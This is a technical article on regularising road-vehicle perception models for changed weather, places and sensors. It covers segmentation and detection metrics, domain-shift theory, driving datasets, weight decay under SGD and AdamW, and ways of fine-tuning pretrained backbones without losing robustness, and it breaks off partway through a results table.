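# Regularising road-vehicle perception models for changed weather, places and sensors

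## What regularisers do, and what changes between training and the road

A perception model is the part of an automated vehicle's software that turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as where the road runs, which shapes are cars and whether someone is standing at the kerb. Most readings come from cameras and lidar, a scanner that sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from their echoes. Nearly all perception models are neural networks. Engineers fit a network's many adjustable numbers, called weights, to labelled examples.

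A regulariser is any change to this training meant to improve performance on unseen data rather than on the training data. Standard examples are weight decay (shrinking every weight by a small fraction at each training step) and dropout (randomly setting some of the network's internal values to zero). In textbooks, "unseen" usually means new examples from the same source as the training data. But a model trained on dry German streets may have to work in Swiss fog, in Phoenix or with a cheaper camera, and a regulariser that helps in the first case may not help in these.

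### Tasks and scores

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class, such as road, car or person. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For one class, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, compute it over the whole test set as

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the pixels that the model correctly gives to the class, FP the pixels it wrongly gives to the class, and FN the pixels of the class that it misses. Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrian pixels, and the model marks 900 pixels as pedestrian and is right about 700 of them. Then TP is 700, FP is 200, FN is 300, and the IoU is 700/1,200, or 58.3 per cent. If road scores 95 and car scores 85, the mean over the three classes (mIoU) is 79.4.

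Driving benchmarks mostly report mIoU averaged over the 19 Cityscapes classes, which gives a rare class as much weight as the road. Within a class, however, larger objects count for more. A pedestrian close to the car covers far more pixels than one at the next junction, so mIoU can be high even when the model misses distant people. Cordts and colleagues proposed a second score that corrects for object size, but plain mIoU is still the usual headline figure.

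Object detection asks for boxes instead of pixels. In 2D detection the model draws a rectangle in the image. In 3D detection it places an upright box in space, which takes seven numbers: three for the centre, three for the size and one for the heading. Each box comes with a confidence. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall and usually costs precision. Average precision (AP) summarises that trade-off. Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2019), in *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving*, the paper behind the Waymo Open Dataset, define it as

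AP = 100 × ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr

AP is 100 times the average, over all recall levels r from 0 to 1, of the best precision p available at that recall or a higher one. Suppose there are four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. It finds the first two pedestrians at a precision of 1 and the third at 3/4, because one of the four boxes so far was wrong. It never finds the fourth, which contributes 0. AP is therefore 100 × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or 68.75.

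Datasets use different rules for counting a predicted box as right. Waymo's rule requires enough overlap with the true box for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. In *nuScenes*, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) use the distance between box centres on the ground and average AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. They chose distance because a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slightly displaced box may not overlap it at all. AP scores under the two rules are therefore not comparable.

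### Splitting the error

Training minimises the average error on a finite sample, because the sample is all that engineers have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, contrast this empirical risk with the population risk, the expected error over everything the same conditions could produce. A network with enough weights can lower the former by fitting accidents of its training images, such as label mistakes or one particular parked van. That is overfitting. The error on the road then splits as follows:

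road error = training error + in-distribution gap + shift gap

The in-distribution gap is the error on new data from the training conditions minus the training error. The shift gap is the error in the changed conditions minus the error on new data from the training conditions. By definition, the training error plus the two gaps equals the error in the changed conditions, but separating the gaps shows what each kind of test can measure. Held-out data from the training conditions can measure the in-distribution gap but not the shift gap.

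The shift gap combines poor generalisation with differences in how hard the images are, so a fall in score across conditions does not by itself measure how badly a model generalises. In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained the same detector on different sets of 30,000 images from their collection of American driving videos. The detector trained on daytime images scored 30.6 AP by day and 23.6 on images from other hours, a drop of 7.0. A detector trained on images from those other hours scored only 25.3 on them. Matching the training data to the test therefore recovered 1.7 points, and most of the drop seems to come from the images being harder. On non-city images, the city-trained detector even outscored the one trained on non-city images, by 26.5 to 24.3.

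Classical regularisation aims to reduce the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same distribution. Tian (2024), in the course slides *Lecture 2*, bounds the error in the target domain (the conditions of use) by four terms. The first is the lowest error that any model of the chosen type could reach there. The second is the error from learning from a limited sample, which grows with the square root of the ratio of model capacity to the number of training examples. The other two measure how far the labelling rule and the inputs differ from those of the source domain, where the training data come from. Limiting capacity, as weight decay does in effect, shrinks the second term but risks excluding the best model. Neither limiting capacity nor collecting more source-domain data changes the differences between the domains. Such capacity measures are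 far too crude to predict the error of a large network, but the bound is still useful for separating the sources of error.

A regulariser may also narrow the shift gap as a side effect, but nothing in the source data forces it to. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), describes datasets in which several cues vary together so perfectly that any one of them suffices for full accuracy. For example, if the road in every training image is dark grey and lies between two kerbs, a model that relies on colour and a model that relies on layout make the same predictions, both on the training images and on held-out images from the same streets. Their predictions differ when snow changes the road's colour. Weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. If that is the one based on colour, more weight decay makes the model worse in snow while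 the validation score stays the same or improves.

### The Ben-David bound

The standard theoretical statement about changed conditions comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a classifier h from a class H of possible classifiers, and leaving out a term for estimating the divergence from finite samples:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

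Here ε_T(h) is the error in the target domain and ε_S(h) is the error on new data from the source domain. The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree differs between source and target inputs. It is twice the largest such difference over all pairs in H, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. Target error is therefore at most the source error, plus a measure of how much the inputs differ for this class of models, plus a penalty if no one model suits both domains. If source error is 5 per cent, half the divergence is 0.10 and λ is 3 per cent, target error is at most 18 per cent.

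The theorem covers yes-or-no classification, so it applies to segmentation and detection only by analogy. It also has little practical use for driving. Engineers can estimate the divergence without target labels, roughly by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. A modern network can distinguish snowy streets from dry ones almost perfectly, which puts half the divergence near 1, and the bound then allows any error rate up to 100 per cent.

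The bound shows which terms a regulariser can affect. Better regularisation lowers ε_S(h). A more restricted class H also tends to lower the divergence, since it contains fewer pairs of classifiers that could disagree, but the restriction can raise λ. Lowering the bound does not guarantee that the target error will fall.

### Weather, places and sensors

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For road vehicles, it helps to group shifts by what they change.

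Changes in weather and light mostly alter the sensor data, while cars and people keep their shapes. Pixels lose contrast and colour, and some no longer carry any information. In *ACDC*, a dataset of fog, night, rain and snow, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) found image regions that their annotators could label only with the help of the video and a clear-weather photograph of the same place. A regulariser cannot restore information that is missing from a single image. Milder changes also affect accuracy. A network that Cordts and colleagues tested within Cityscapes scored 4.5 points higher on images from cold days, which they attributed to softer, cloudier light. Lidar emits its own light, so it works in the dark, but fog, rain and dust reflect its pulses and add points where there is no object. Weather also changes class frequencies, though less directly, for instance when snow covers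 the road surface or fewer people walk.

Scenes differ from place to place. Caesar and colleagues chose Boston and Singapore for their differences in vegetation, buildings, vehicles, road markings and side of the road. These all change the pixels, and different vehicles also change the shapes in the lidar points. Yu and colleagues observed that a model trained on Cityscapes could not recognise American traffic signs. Class frequencies can also change greatly. Their training-set counts give 7.0 people per image in Cityscapes, 1.2 in BDD100K and 0.8 in KITTI, an older dataset from Karlsruhe. The kind of street can matter as much as the country. Cityscapes is also mostly German, but it has more than seven times as many people per image as KITTI because it shows busy inner cities rather than quieter suburbs.

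A new sensor samples the same scene differently. A camera with another lens or resolution changes how many pixels a pedestrian fills at a given distance. For lidar, Sun and colleagues count an average of 177,000 points per frame in Waymo's data, 120,000 in KITTI and 34,000 in nuScenes, so the same parked car can appear as a dense outline in one dataset and a few scattered points in another. The recorded class frequencies can also change, because annotators label what the sensors register. The nuScenes dataset includes objects that at least one lidar or radar point touches, while KITTI includes only objects in the frontal view.

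### Generalisation and adaptation

Domain generalisation means training a model for conditions without using any data from them. If training uses such data, labelled or not, the task is domain adaptation. For example, an engineer who trains a model on a thousand unlabelled photographs of Oslo in winter is adapting it to Oslo. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) argue that adaptation is often not enough for driving because the target data may not exist yet and there are too many possible domains to adapt to each.

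Using target data does not guarantee a gain either. When Sakaridis and colleagues tested the adaptation methods available in 2021, a segmentation model trained only on Cityscapes scored 38.0 mIoU on ACDC. Of the methods that also used unlabelled ACDC images, four scored between 32.7 and 37.7, and FDA scored 45.7.

The rest of this section is about domain generalisation. Its boundary has blurred, because most strong models now start from a backbone (the large part of the network that turns an image into features) that others have pretrained on huge web collections, which may well include snowy streets. Schwonberg and Gottschalk compare models trained on video-game images and tested on real streets. The best model with an older backbone, pretrained on ImageNet photos, averaged 48.0 mIoU. The best with a vision foundation model, a backbone with much larger and more varied pretraining, averaged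 68.3. "Unseen" in such results means that the labelled training data came from elsewhere.

### The datasets

Eight datasets recur in the driving evidence. GTA5 is the only one made from a video game, Grand Theft Auto V, whose frames Richter, Vineet and colleagues (2016) extracted and labelled in *Playing for Data*. The details below come from each dataset's own paper, except those for KITTI and Mapillary, which come mainly from the comparisons by Caesar and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues.

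| Dataset | Place | Sensor | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTA5 | Fictional game world | Rendered images, 1914 × 1052 | Synthetic; 24,966 labelled frames |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly in Germany | Stereo camera behind the windscreen | Daytime, spring to autumn; no heavy rain or snow |
| BDD100K | New York, San Francisco Bay Area, other US regions | Drivers' own cameras, 1280 × 720 | Day and night, rain, snow |
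| Mapillary | Worldwide | Many different cameras | Varied, including night and rain |
| ACDC | Switzerland | One GoPro camera, 1080p | Fog, night, rain and snow, about 1,000 images each |
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | Four cameras, one lidar | No night or rain |
| Waymo | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | Five cameras, five lidars | About 10% of training and validation scenes at night |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | Six cameras, one 32-beam lidar, five radars | 19.4% of labelled frames in rain, 11.6% at night |

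For segmentation, *Leveraging Depth and Language for Open-Vocabulary Domain-Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2025) lists three standard tests: training on GTA5 and testing on Cityscapes, BDD100K and Mapillary; training on Cityscapes and testing on BDD100K, Mapillary and GTA5; and training on Cityscapes and testing on ACDC. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) benchmarks on the same five datasets.

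Tests that use the same dataset can still differ. The experiments in *SAGE* (2025), for example, crop and resize all images to 512 × 512 pixels, which makes small objects harder to find than at full resolution. About 40 per cent of BDD100K's detection images show night, but Sakaridis and colleagues counted only 345 night images among the 10,000 with segmentation labels, and they found severe errors in the labels for adverse conditions. BDD100K is therefore a much better segmentation test for American streets and dashboard cameras than for darkness.

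Most of these pairings also change several things at once. Going from Cityscapes to ACDC changes the country and camera as well as the weather, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to weather. ACDC partly solves this by matching each bad-weather image with a clear daytime image taken on the same route with the same camera.

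## Setting weight decay

Weight decay shrinks a model's weights during training, so a weight stays large only if fitting the data keeps enlarging it. Most training recipes for driving models include weight decay but report only a value, such as "weight decay 0.01". That value means little by itself because its effect depends on the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning rate (which scales each change), the length of training and the kind of layer.

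### Two update rules

The older way to shrink weights is an L2 penalty. The engineer adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength. The gradient of this penalty is λw. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts the gradient times the learning rate η, so with g for the gradient of the original loss, each step becomes

w ← w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

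Under SGD, then, the penalty and weight decay are the same thing. Under Adam, a widely used optimiser, they are not. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of its square, and divides one by the root of the other. Weights with habitually large gradients and weights with tiny ones therefore move at similar speeds. The two ways of shrinking become:

L2 penalty: w ← w − η m′/(√v′ + ε), with m′ and v′ taken from g + λw

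Decoupled decay (AdamW): w ← w − η m/(√v + ε) − ηλw, with m and v taken from g alone

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, with η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. AdamW's weight decay subtracts 0.00001 from each weight per step. With an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the weight's typical gradient, so the penalty subtracts about 0.000001 from the first weight and 0.0001 from the second. The penalty shrinks the first weight a hundred times more slowly only because that weight's gradients are larger.

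*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW and proved that no single L2 penalty strength can reproduce its steps when the optimiser scales updates differently for different weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photos, Adam did no better with the best L2 penalty than with none, while AdamW cut the test error by about 15 per cent in relative terms. The CIFAR-10 results are in-distribution and do not cover driving data.

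The same weight decay value has different effects in different versions of AdamW. The original formula leaves the initial learning rate out of the decay term, but common libraries multiply by it, as does *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2023). The formula above uses this form too. At a learning rate of 0.001, a decay of 0.00025 in the original notation equals 0.25 in the library's. The library form is only partly "decoupled", because halving the learning rate also halves the shrinkage.

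### How much a run shrinks the weights

Without gradient updates, weight decay λ at a constant learning rate η would multiply each weight by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ over T steps, which is very close to exp(−ηλT). If the learning rate changes during the run, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces ηT in the exponent.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, used AdamW with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, a decay of 0.01 and 20,000 steps. The exponent, the product of these three numbers, is 0.006, so decay has almost no effect. It removes at most 0.6 per cent of a weight, and less in practice because their schedule lowers the learning rate during the run. A decay ten times larger would still remove only about 6 per cent.

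With a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, a decay of 0.05 and 160,000 steps, the exponent is 1.6 and about 20 per cent of the starting weight is left. If the learning rate instead falls linearly to zero, the exponent halves and 45 per cent is left.

These figures give the share of the starting weight that survives in the final one. They do not predict the final size of the weights, because gradients also add to the weights throughout training. Losing the starting values does no harm when a network starts from random numbers, but in a pretrained backbone those values hold what the model learned in pretraining. L2-SP avoids that loss by penalising distance from the pretrained weights instead of distance from zero. The selective projection decay of *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) also avoids it.

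### Decay before a normalisation layer

In many layers of a perception network, shrinking the weights does not make the function simpler, so the usual explanation of weight decay does not apply to them. These layers are followed by a normalisation layer, which subtracts the mean of their outputs, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Halving all the weights in the layer before it also halves the mean and standard deviation, so the normalised result is exactly the same.

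*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) showed that weight decay changes the speed of learning by shortening the weight vector. A step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one, and before a normalisation layer the gradient also grows as the vector gets shorter. Under SGD the effective learning rate is therefore η/‖w‖², so halving the length of the vector quadruples it. Under Adam it is η/‖w‖, because Adam divides out the size of the gradient.

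Without decay, the effective learning rate keeps falling because the weight vector keeps growing. The gradient is at right angles to the vector, so by Pythagoras every step makes it a little longer. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate fell by a factor of 10 over the first 50 passes through the data without decay, but with decay it stayed roughly constant within each stage of the schedule. This difference explained nearly all of decay's benefit on unseen data.

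Gradient updates lengthen a weight vector and weight decay shortens it, until the two effects balance. For AdamW with learning rate η and weight decay λ, Kosson and colleagues calculate that the length of a vector of C weights settles near √(ηC/2λ), and that each step then turns the vector by about √(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁)) radians. Here β₁, usually 0.9, controls how long past gradients influence Adam's updates. The derivation treats gradients as pure noise, but its predictions held up well in real networks. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay of 0.05, the turn is about 0.06 degrees per step.

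Reaching that balance takes time. In their model, the distance between the squared length and its final value shrinks by a factor of exp(−2ηλT). At a constant learning rate, the 160,000-step run closes about 96 per cent of that distance and the 20,000-step run about 1 per cent, so decay hardly affects the effective learning rate in the 20,000-step run either.

Weight decay still has its textbook effect in layers that are not followed by normalisation, especially the last layer, which turns features into class scores.

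Engineers usually exempt biases (constants that a layer adds to its output) and the scales and shifts of normalisation layers from weight decay. A bias only moves a threshold, so shrinking it does not make the network less sensitive to its input. Kosson and colleagues describe decaying only the weight vectors as common and good practice, but there is little experimental evidence for the exemption. Van Laarhoven left scales and shifts out of the penalty but got the same results in preliminary tests that included them. The exemption is a harmless default, and anyone comparing two training recipes should check that both use it.

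### Which cue the smallest weights pick

Suppose a last layer has to output y = 1 for a pedestrian and y = 0 for background, using two features, shape and brightness. In the training images, shape equals y and brightness equals 3y. The layer computes a × shape + b × brightness, so any weights with a + 3b = 1 fit these images perfectly. Using shape alone requires a = 1, which gives a² + b² = 1. Using brightness alone requires b = 1/3, which gives a² + b² = 0.111. The smallest sum of squares for a perfect fit is 0.1, at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3.

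With those weights, shape contributes 0.1 to the output for a pedestrian and brightness contributes 0.9. If fog removes the brightness feature, the output drops from 1 to 0.1, which is nearly the value for background. As with the grey road under snow, testing on held-out images from clear days cannot reveal the problem.

If the two features had equal scale, so that brightness was also y, the smallest weights would be 0.5 and 0.5. Fog would then leave an output of 0.5, which is still bad but keeps half of the evidence instead of a tenth. The uneven split came entirely from the features' units, and these are unrelated to which feature survives fog.

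Tuning λ does not reduce the layer's reliance on brightness relative to shape. If the layer minimises (1 − a − 3b)² + λ(a² + b²), where a is the weight on shape and b the weight on brightness, then a = 1/(10 + λ) and b = 3/(10 + λ), so brightness contributes nine times as much as shape at every value of λ. Increasing λ shrinks both contributions by the same factor. Training on images in which brightness varies independently of the label would change the ratio, as would rescaling the features.

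Starting with both weights at zero, AdamW would not find the smallest-norm fit, because it divides each gradient by that gradient's typical size. The two weights therefore grow at the same rate, to about 0.25 each, and shape contributes 25 per cent of the output.

Real networks are less predictable than this. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 toy models to recognise balanced strings of brackets. The models could fit the training data equally well by counting the opening and closing brackets or by checking that they nested properly. All reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar strings, adding weight decay of 0.001 or 0.01 made counting more common in models with one or three layers, but made nesting more common in models with two. Testing is therefore needed to establish whether decay favours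 shape or brightness.

### Values in released recipes

The table lists settings from papers and official configuration files. The last column is the learning rate multiplied by the decay, which is the fraction of each weight that decay removes per step at the listed rate. For the lidar rows, this assumes decoupled decay. The label "Adam" is not enough to tell whether decay is decoupled, so anyone reusing a recipe has to check the code.

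| Task | Model and data | Optimiser | Learning rate | Decay | Rate × decay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation in bad weather (fixed outdoor cameras, not driving) | SegMAN-S, UG2+ | AdamW | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Driving segmentation | DeepLabV3+, ACDC after Cityscapes | SGD | 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.003 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Camera 3D detection | BEVFormer | AdamW | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
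| Camera 3D detection | BEVFormer v2, InternImage-B | AdamW | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Lidar detection | PV-RCNN, KITTI | Adam | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lidar detection | PV-RCNN, ONCE | Adam | 0.003 | 0.01 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lidar detection | CenterPoint, nuScenes | Adam | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lidar detection | DSVT, Waymo | Adam | 0.003 | 0.05 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The first row is the recipe of Xu and colleagues, and the second comes from *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2023). The shrinkage under SGD is stronger than the listed figure suggests, because the SGD recipe uses momentum of 0.9, which carries 90 per cent of each step over into the next. The L2 penalty is part of the step, so its effect builds up about tenfold.

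The recipes' weight decay values differ by a factor of 50, but the products of learning rate and weight decay differ by a factor of 500. Four of the eight recipes use a decay of 0.01 with AdamW or Adam, at learning rates from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.003, and a fifth does the same at the training scale of another lidar dataset. Copying 0.01 from one recipe to another can therefore change the strength of the decay a hundredfold. Over 80,000 steps at a constant learning rate, BEVFormer's setting would shrink a weight by 15 per cent, but a weight in its backbone, which trains at a tenth of that rate, would shrink by less than 2 per cent.

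None of these values comes with a record of tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues write that BEVFormer's training settings, which include weight decay, follow earlier methods. Xu and colleagues tried more than 45 configurations, but their ablations vary the data, augmentation and architecture, not weight decay. The configuration files for the lidar detectors give no reasons for their values. One file for PointPillars, another lidar detector, still contains an unused SGD line with a decay of 0.0001 next to the Adam setting of 0.01. All of these values are best treated as starting points that happened to work.

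### Sweeps scored under changed conditions

We found no controlled sweep of weight decay for driving segmentation that reports an out-of-distribution score, and the detection settings above don't come with one either. The closest evidence is from general image classification.

*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) varies weight decay together with architecture and learning rate on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photos from automatic camera traps, and compares each model's score in the training conditions with its score in changed ones. Among models fine-tuned from ImageNet weights, those with some decay tended to score higher in the changed conditions than models without decay that had the same score in the training conditions. However, the models that scored best in both conditions used no decay. Decay seems to have narrowed the gap partly by lowering the scores themselves, which is a drawback for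 a vehicle model. For models trained from scratch, measurement error was too large to tell whether decay mattered.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration* (2023) also used general images, but its results are more reassuring. SGD with a decay of 0.0001 was best or nearly best at every learning rate, both on in-distribution validation data and out of distribution. This held for all four architectures shown. Calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, showed no clear trend with decay.

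These results differ on whether zero is the best weight decay, and neither involves streets, pixel labels or lidar. They still suggest that a sweep should include zero, and that engineers should compare absolute scores in the changed conditions as well as the drop in score.

### Running a sweep

Weight decay should be searched on a logarithmic grid, because doubling a tiny value has little effect. It also helps to choose values by how much they shrink the weights over the whole run. If the learning rate starts at 10⁻⁴ and falls linearly to zero over 80,000 steps, the learning rates sum to 4. AdamW decays of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3 then shrink the starting weights by about 1, 4, 11, 33 and 70 per cent. These five values and zero make a reasonable first sweep, which takes 18 runs at three learning rates, each about three times the last.

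The sweep has to include the learning rate because the best decay depends on it. In Loshchilov and Hutter's CIFAR-10 grid for SGD with an L2 penalty, the good settings lay along a diagonal, and changing only the learning rate or only the penalty could make a good setting worse. Van Laarhoven found the same dependence on CIFAR-10 with a small normalised network. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the best learning rate was proportional to 1/λ under SGD and to 1/√λ under Adam. If an engineer fixes the learning rate before sweeping decay, the best decay found may only be compensating for a poor learning rate.

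The schedule should stay at its full length. Loshchilov and Hutter found that longer runs need less weight decay. They proposed making decay proportional to one over the square root of the number of steps. By that rule, the best value from a pilot of a quarter of the length should be halved for the full run. Holding total shrinkage constant would instead mean quartering the pilot value. They based their rule on a few experiments, so it is safer to test both values.

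Language models show the same dependence on training length. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a one-billion-parameter model had its lowest validation loss at a weight decay of 0.6, but at 0.1 when trained on seven times as much text. It also reports that the value with the lowest pretraining loss was often not the best after fine-tuning. For two of the smaller models, 0.5 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 1.0 was best after fine-tuning. It is unknown whether vision backbones for driving behave this way.

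Tuning on a small network and carrying the settings over to a large one is also risky. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, found that weight decay made it easier to describe with a formula how the best learning rate of language models changes with size. But when the amount of training text grew in proportion to the model, weight decay also made errors in extrapolating that rate more harmful.

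Too much weight decay usually shows first in the training loss, which stays high along with the validation loss because the network can no longer fit its training data. Accuracy can drop abruptly as decay increases. In a sweep of an image classifier in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), accuracy was similar for decays from 0.00005 to 0.005 and fell drastically above 0.01. The sweep measured ordinary test accuracy on general images, and the thresholds are specific to that network and learning rate.

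In normalised networks, excess decay can also look like an excessive learning rate. *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* (2019) explains that as the weights approach zero, the effective learning rate grows without limit until gradients overflow and training fails. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) connects the same combination of normalisation and decay to sudden spikes in the loss. In its experiments with decays from 0.01 to 0.1, the weights before normalisation layers shrank much faster than those of the output layer. Logging the norm of each layer's weights therefore gives an early warning that the overall average may hide.

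Too little decay is harder to recognise. Weights before normalisation layers keep growing, and learning slows earlier than scheduled. For weights with no normalisation layer after them, the training loss may keep falling while the validation loss rises, but too little data or augmentation produces the same pattern. If every value in the sweep scores about the same as zero decay, the most likely reason is that all the values were too low. The shrinkage formula can confirm this without another run.

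## Fine-tuning a pretrained backbone without losing its robustness

To use a pretrained backbone, an engineer adds a head, which turns features into pixel classes or boxes, and fine-tunes the network by continuing to train it on labelled driving data. (Segmentation and detection papers usually call the head a decoder.) Fine-tuning raises the score on streets like those in the data, but it can make the backbone worse in conditions missing from the data, even ones it handled well before. Ordinary weight decay doesn't prevent this, because it pulls weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values.

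### How features get distorted

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared fine-tuning the whole network with linear probing, which freezes the backbone and trains only a linear head. The results were averaged over ten distribution shifts in general image classification, none of them from driving. Fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing on new images from the training conditions (85 per cent against 83) but lower on the shifted images (59 per cent against 66).

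The damage happens because the head and the backbone learn at the same time. A new head starts with random weights, so its first errors are large, and gradient descent reduces them partly by changing the backbone. But the backbone's features change only for the kinds of input in the training data. In the linear networks for which Kumar and colleagues proved the effect, the gradient is exactly zero in any input direction absent from the training data. The head then adjusts to features that have changed for some inputs but not for others.

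A small example shows how fine-tuning can reduce robustness. Suppose a pretrained feature equals d + n, where d is daytime evidence of a pedestrian and n is night-time evidence, and the correct output is 2(d + n). All the training images show daytime, so n is always 0. The model computes v × (b·d + n), with the head weight v starting at 0 and the backbone weight b at 1. With the backbone frozen, the head learns v = 2, which is correct by day and by night. If v and b train together, gradient descent with small steps keeps v² − b² constant and ends at v = 1.25 and b = 1.60. Their product is 2, so the daytime output is still correct, but the night-time output is 1.25n instead of 2n.

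Stopping early doesn't help, because v never reaches 2 on its way to 1.25. Lowering the learning rate for the whole network doesn't help either, because the calculation already assumes tiny steps.

Distorting pretrained features does harm only if those features are good. When Kumar and colleagues started from weaker features, or tested on images very close to the training data, fine-tuning could beat linear probing on the shifted images too.

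### Training the head first, slower backbones, freezing and adapters

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues propose training the head on the frozen backbone and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, v reaches 2 before b starts to train, so no error is left and b never changes. Over their ten shifts, this method beat plain fine-tuning by about 10 points on the shifted images and 1 point in-distribution, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less.

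The gain isn't reliable, though. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* reports a similar comparison, with a CLIP backbone fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on four shifted versions of it. Training the head first averaged 46.6 per cent, close to the result for plain fine-tuning, which the paper gives as 47.0, although the four individual scores average 46.0. A frozen backbone averaged 48.8.

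A second remedy is to train the backbone at a lower learning rate than the head. In the pedestrian example, a backbone rate of one tenth of the head's rate gives v = 1.75, which recovers two thirds of the lost night-time output. *Strong but simple* (Hümmer, Schwonberg and colleagues, 2023) and *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman, 2024) both use this ratio for driving segmentation. Kerssies and colleagues report that it worked better in practice than a single rate.

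Some recipes also lower the learning rate with each layer towards the input. For object detection, Hümmer and colleagues multiply it by 0.7 per layer. In a 24-layer backbone, the first layer trains at roughly one four-thousandth of the last layer's rate, so it is nearly frozen.

Hümmer and colleagues trained a segmentation model on GTA5 and froze more and more layers of its backbone, starting from either end. Training every layer scored best on real streets and freezing the last layers came close, but freezing only the early layers lowered the score a lot. This counts against the usual advice to freeze early layers because they detect edges and textures, which all images share. It is also a reason to be wary, in segmentation, of layer-wise learning rates that are much lower for early layers, although the freezing test used only one backbone.

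Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen backbone. A low-rank update, or LoRA, freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to it, so that W = W₀ + AB. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and a rank of 8, A and B together hold 16,384 numbers, 1.6 per cent as many as W₀. Ordinary weight decay works well with LoRA because shrinking A and B towards zero moves W back towards W₀.

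### Penalising distance from the pretrained weights

L2-SP trains all the weights but adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ is the current weights and θ₀ is the pretrained ones. In the pedestrian example, applying it to the backbone weight removes the problem at any strength, because the error and the penalty are both zero at v = 2 and b = 1. Real pretrained features seldom fit a new task unchanged, so keeping the weights close to θ₀ normally raises the training error. A strong penalty stops every layer from learning, including layers that need to change.

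Selective projection decay (SPD) tries to avoid this by pulling back only some layers at each step. For each layer, with g as the gradient of the loss, it works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary Adam step from θ to a provisional θ̃.
2. Compute c = −g·(θ − θ₀). This is negative when moving further from the pretrained weights would raise the loss on the current batch.
3. If c is zero or positive, keep θ̃.
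4. If c is negative, replace θ̃ with θ̃ − λr(θ̃ − θ₀). Here r = max(0, γ̃ − γ)/γ̃, where γ is the layer's distance from θ₀ before the step and γ̃ its distance after.

Suppose a step moves a layer from a distance of 0.50 from its pretrained weights to 0.52. When SPD corrects this step, the layer returns to 0.50 with λ = 1 and ends at 0.48 with λ = 2. SPD does not limit how far a layer can move while the gradients keep agreeing with the direction it has taken. The correction mostly applies to layers that momentum is carrying outwards against the current gradient.

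The paper's segmentation tests used PASCAL-Context, a set of everyday photos, and a small Swin transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The test images were either clean or altered with synthetic fog, blur, noise or brightness changes at five strengths. The scores are mIoU.

| Fine-tuning method | Clean | Corrupted, average | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 66.0 | 44.0 | 22.0 |
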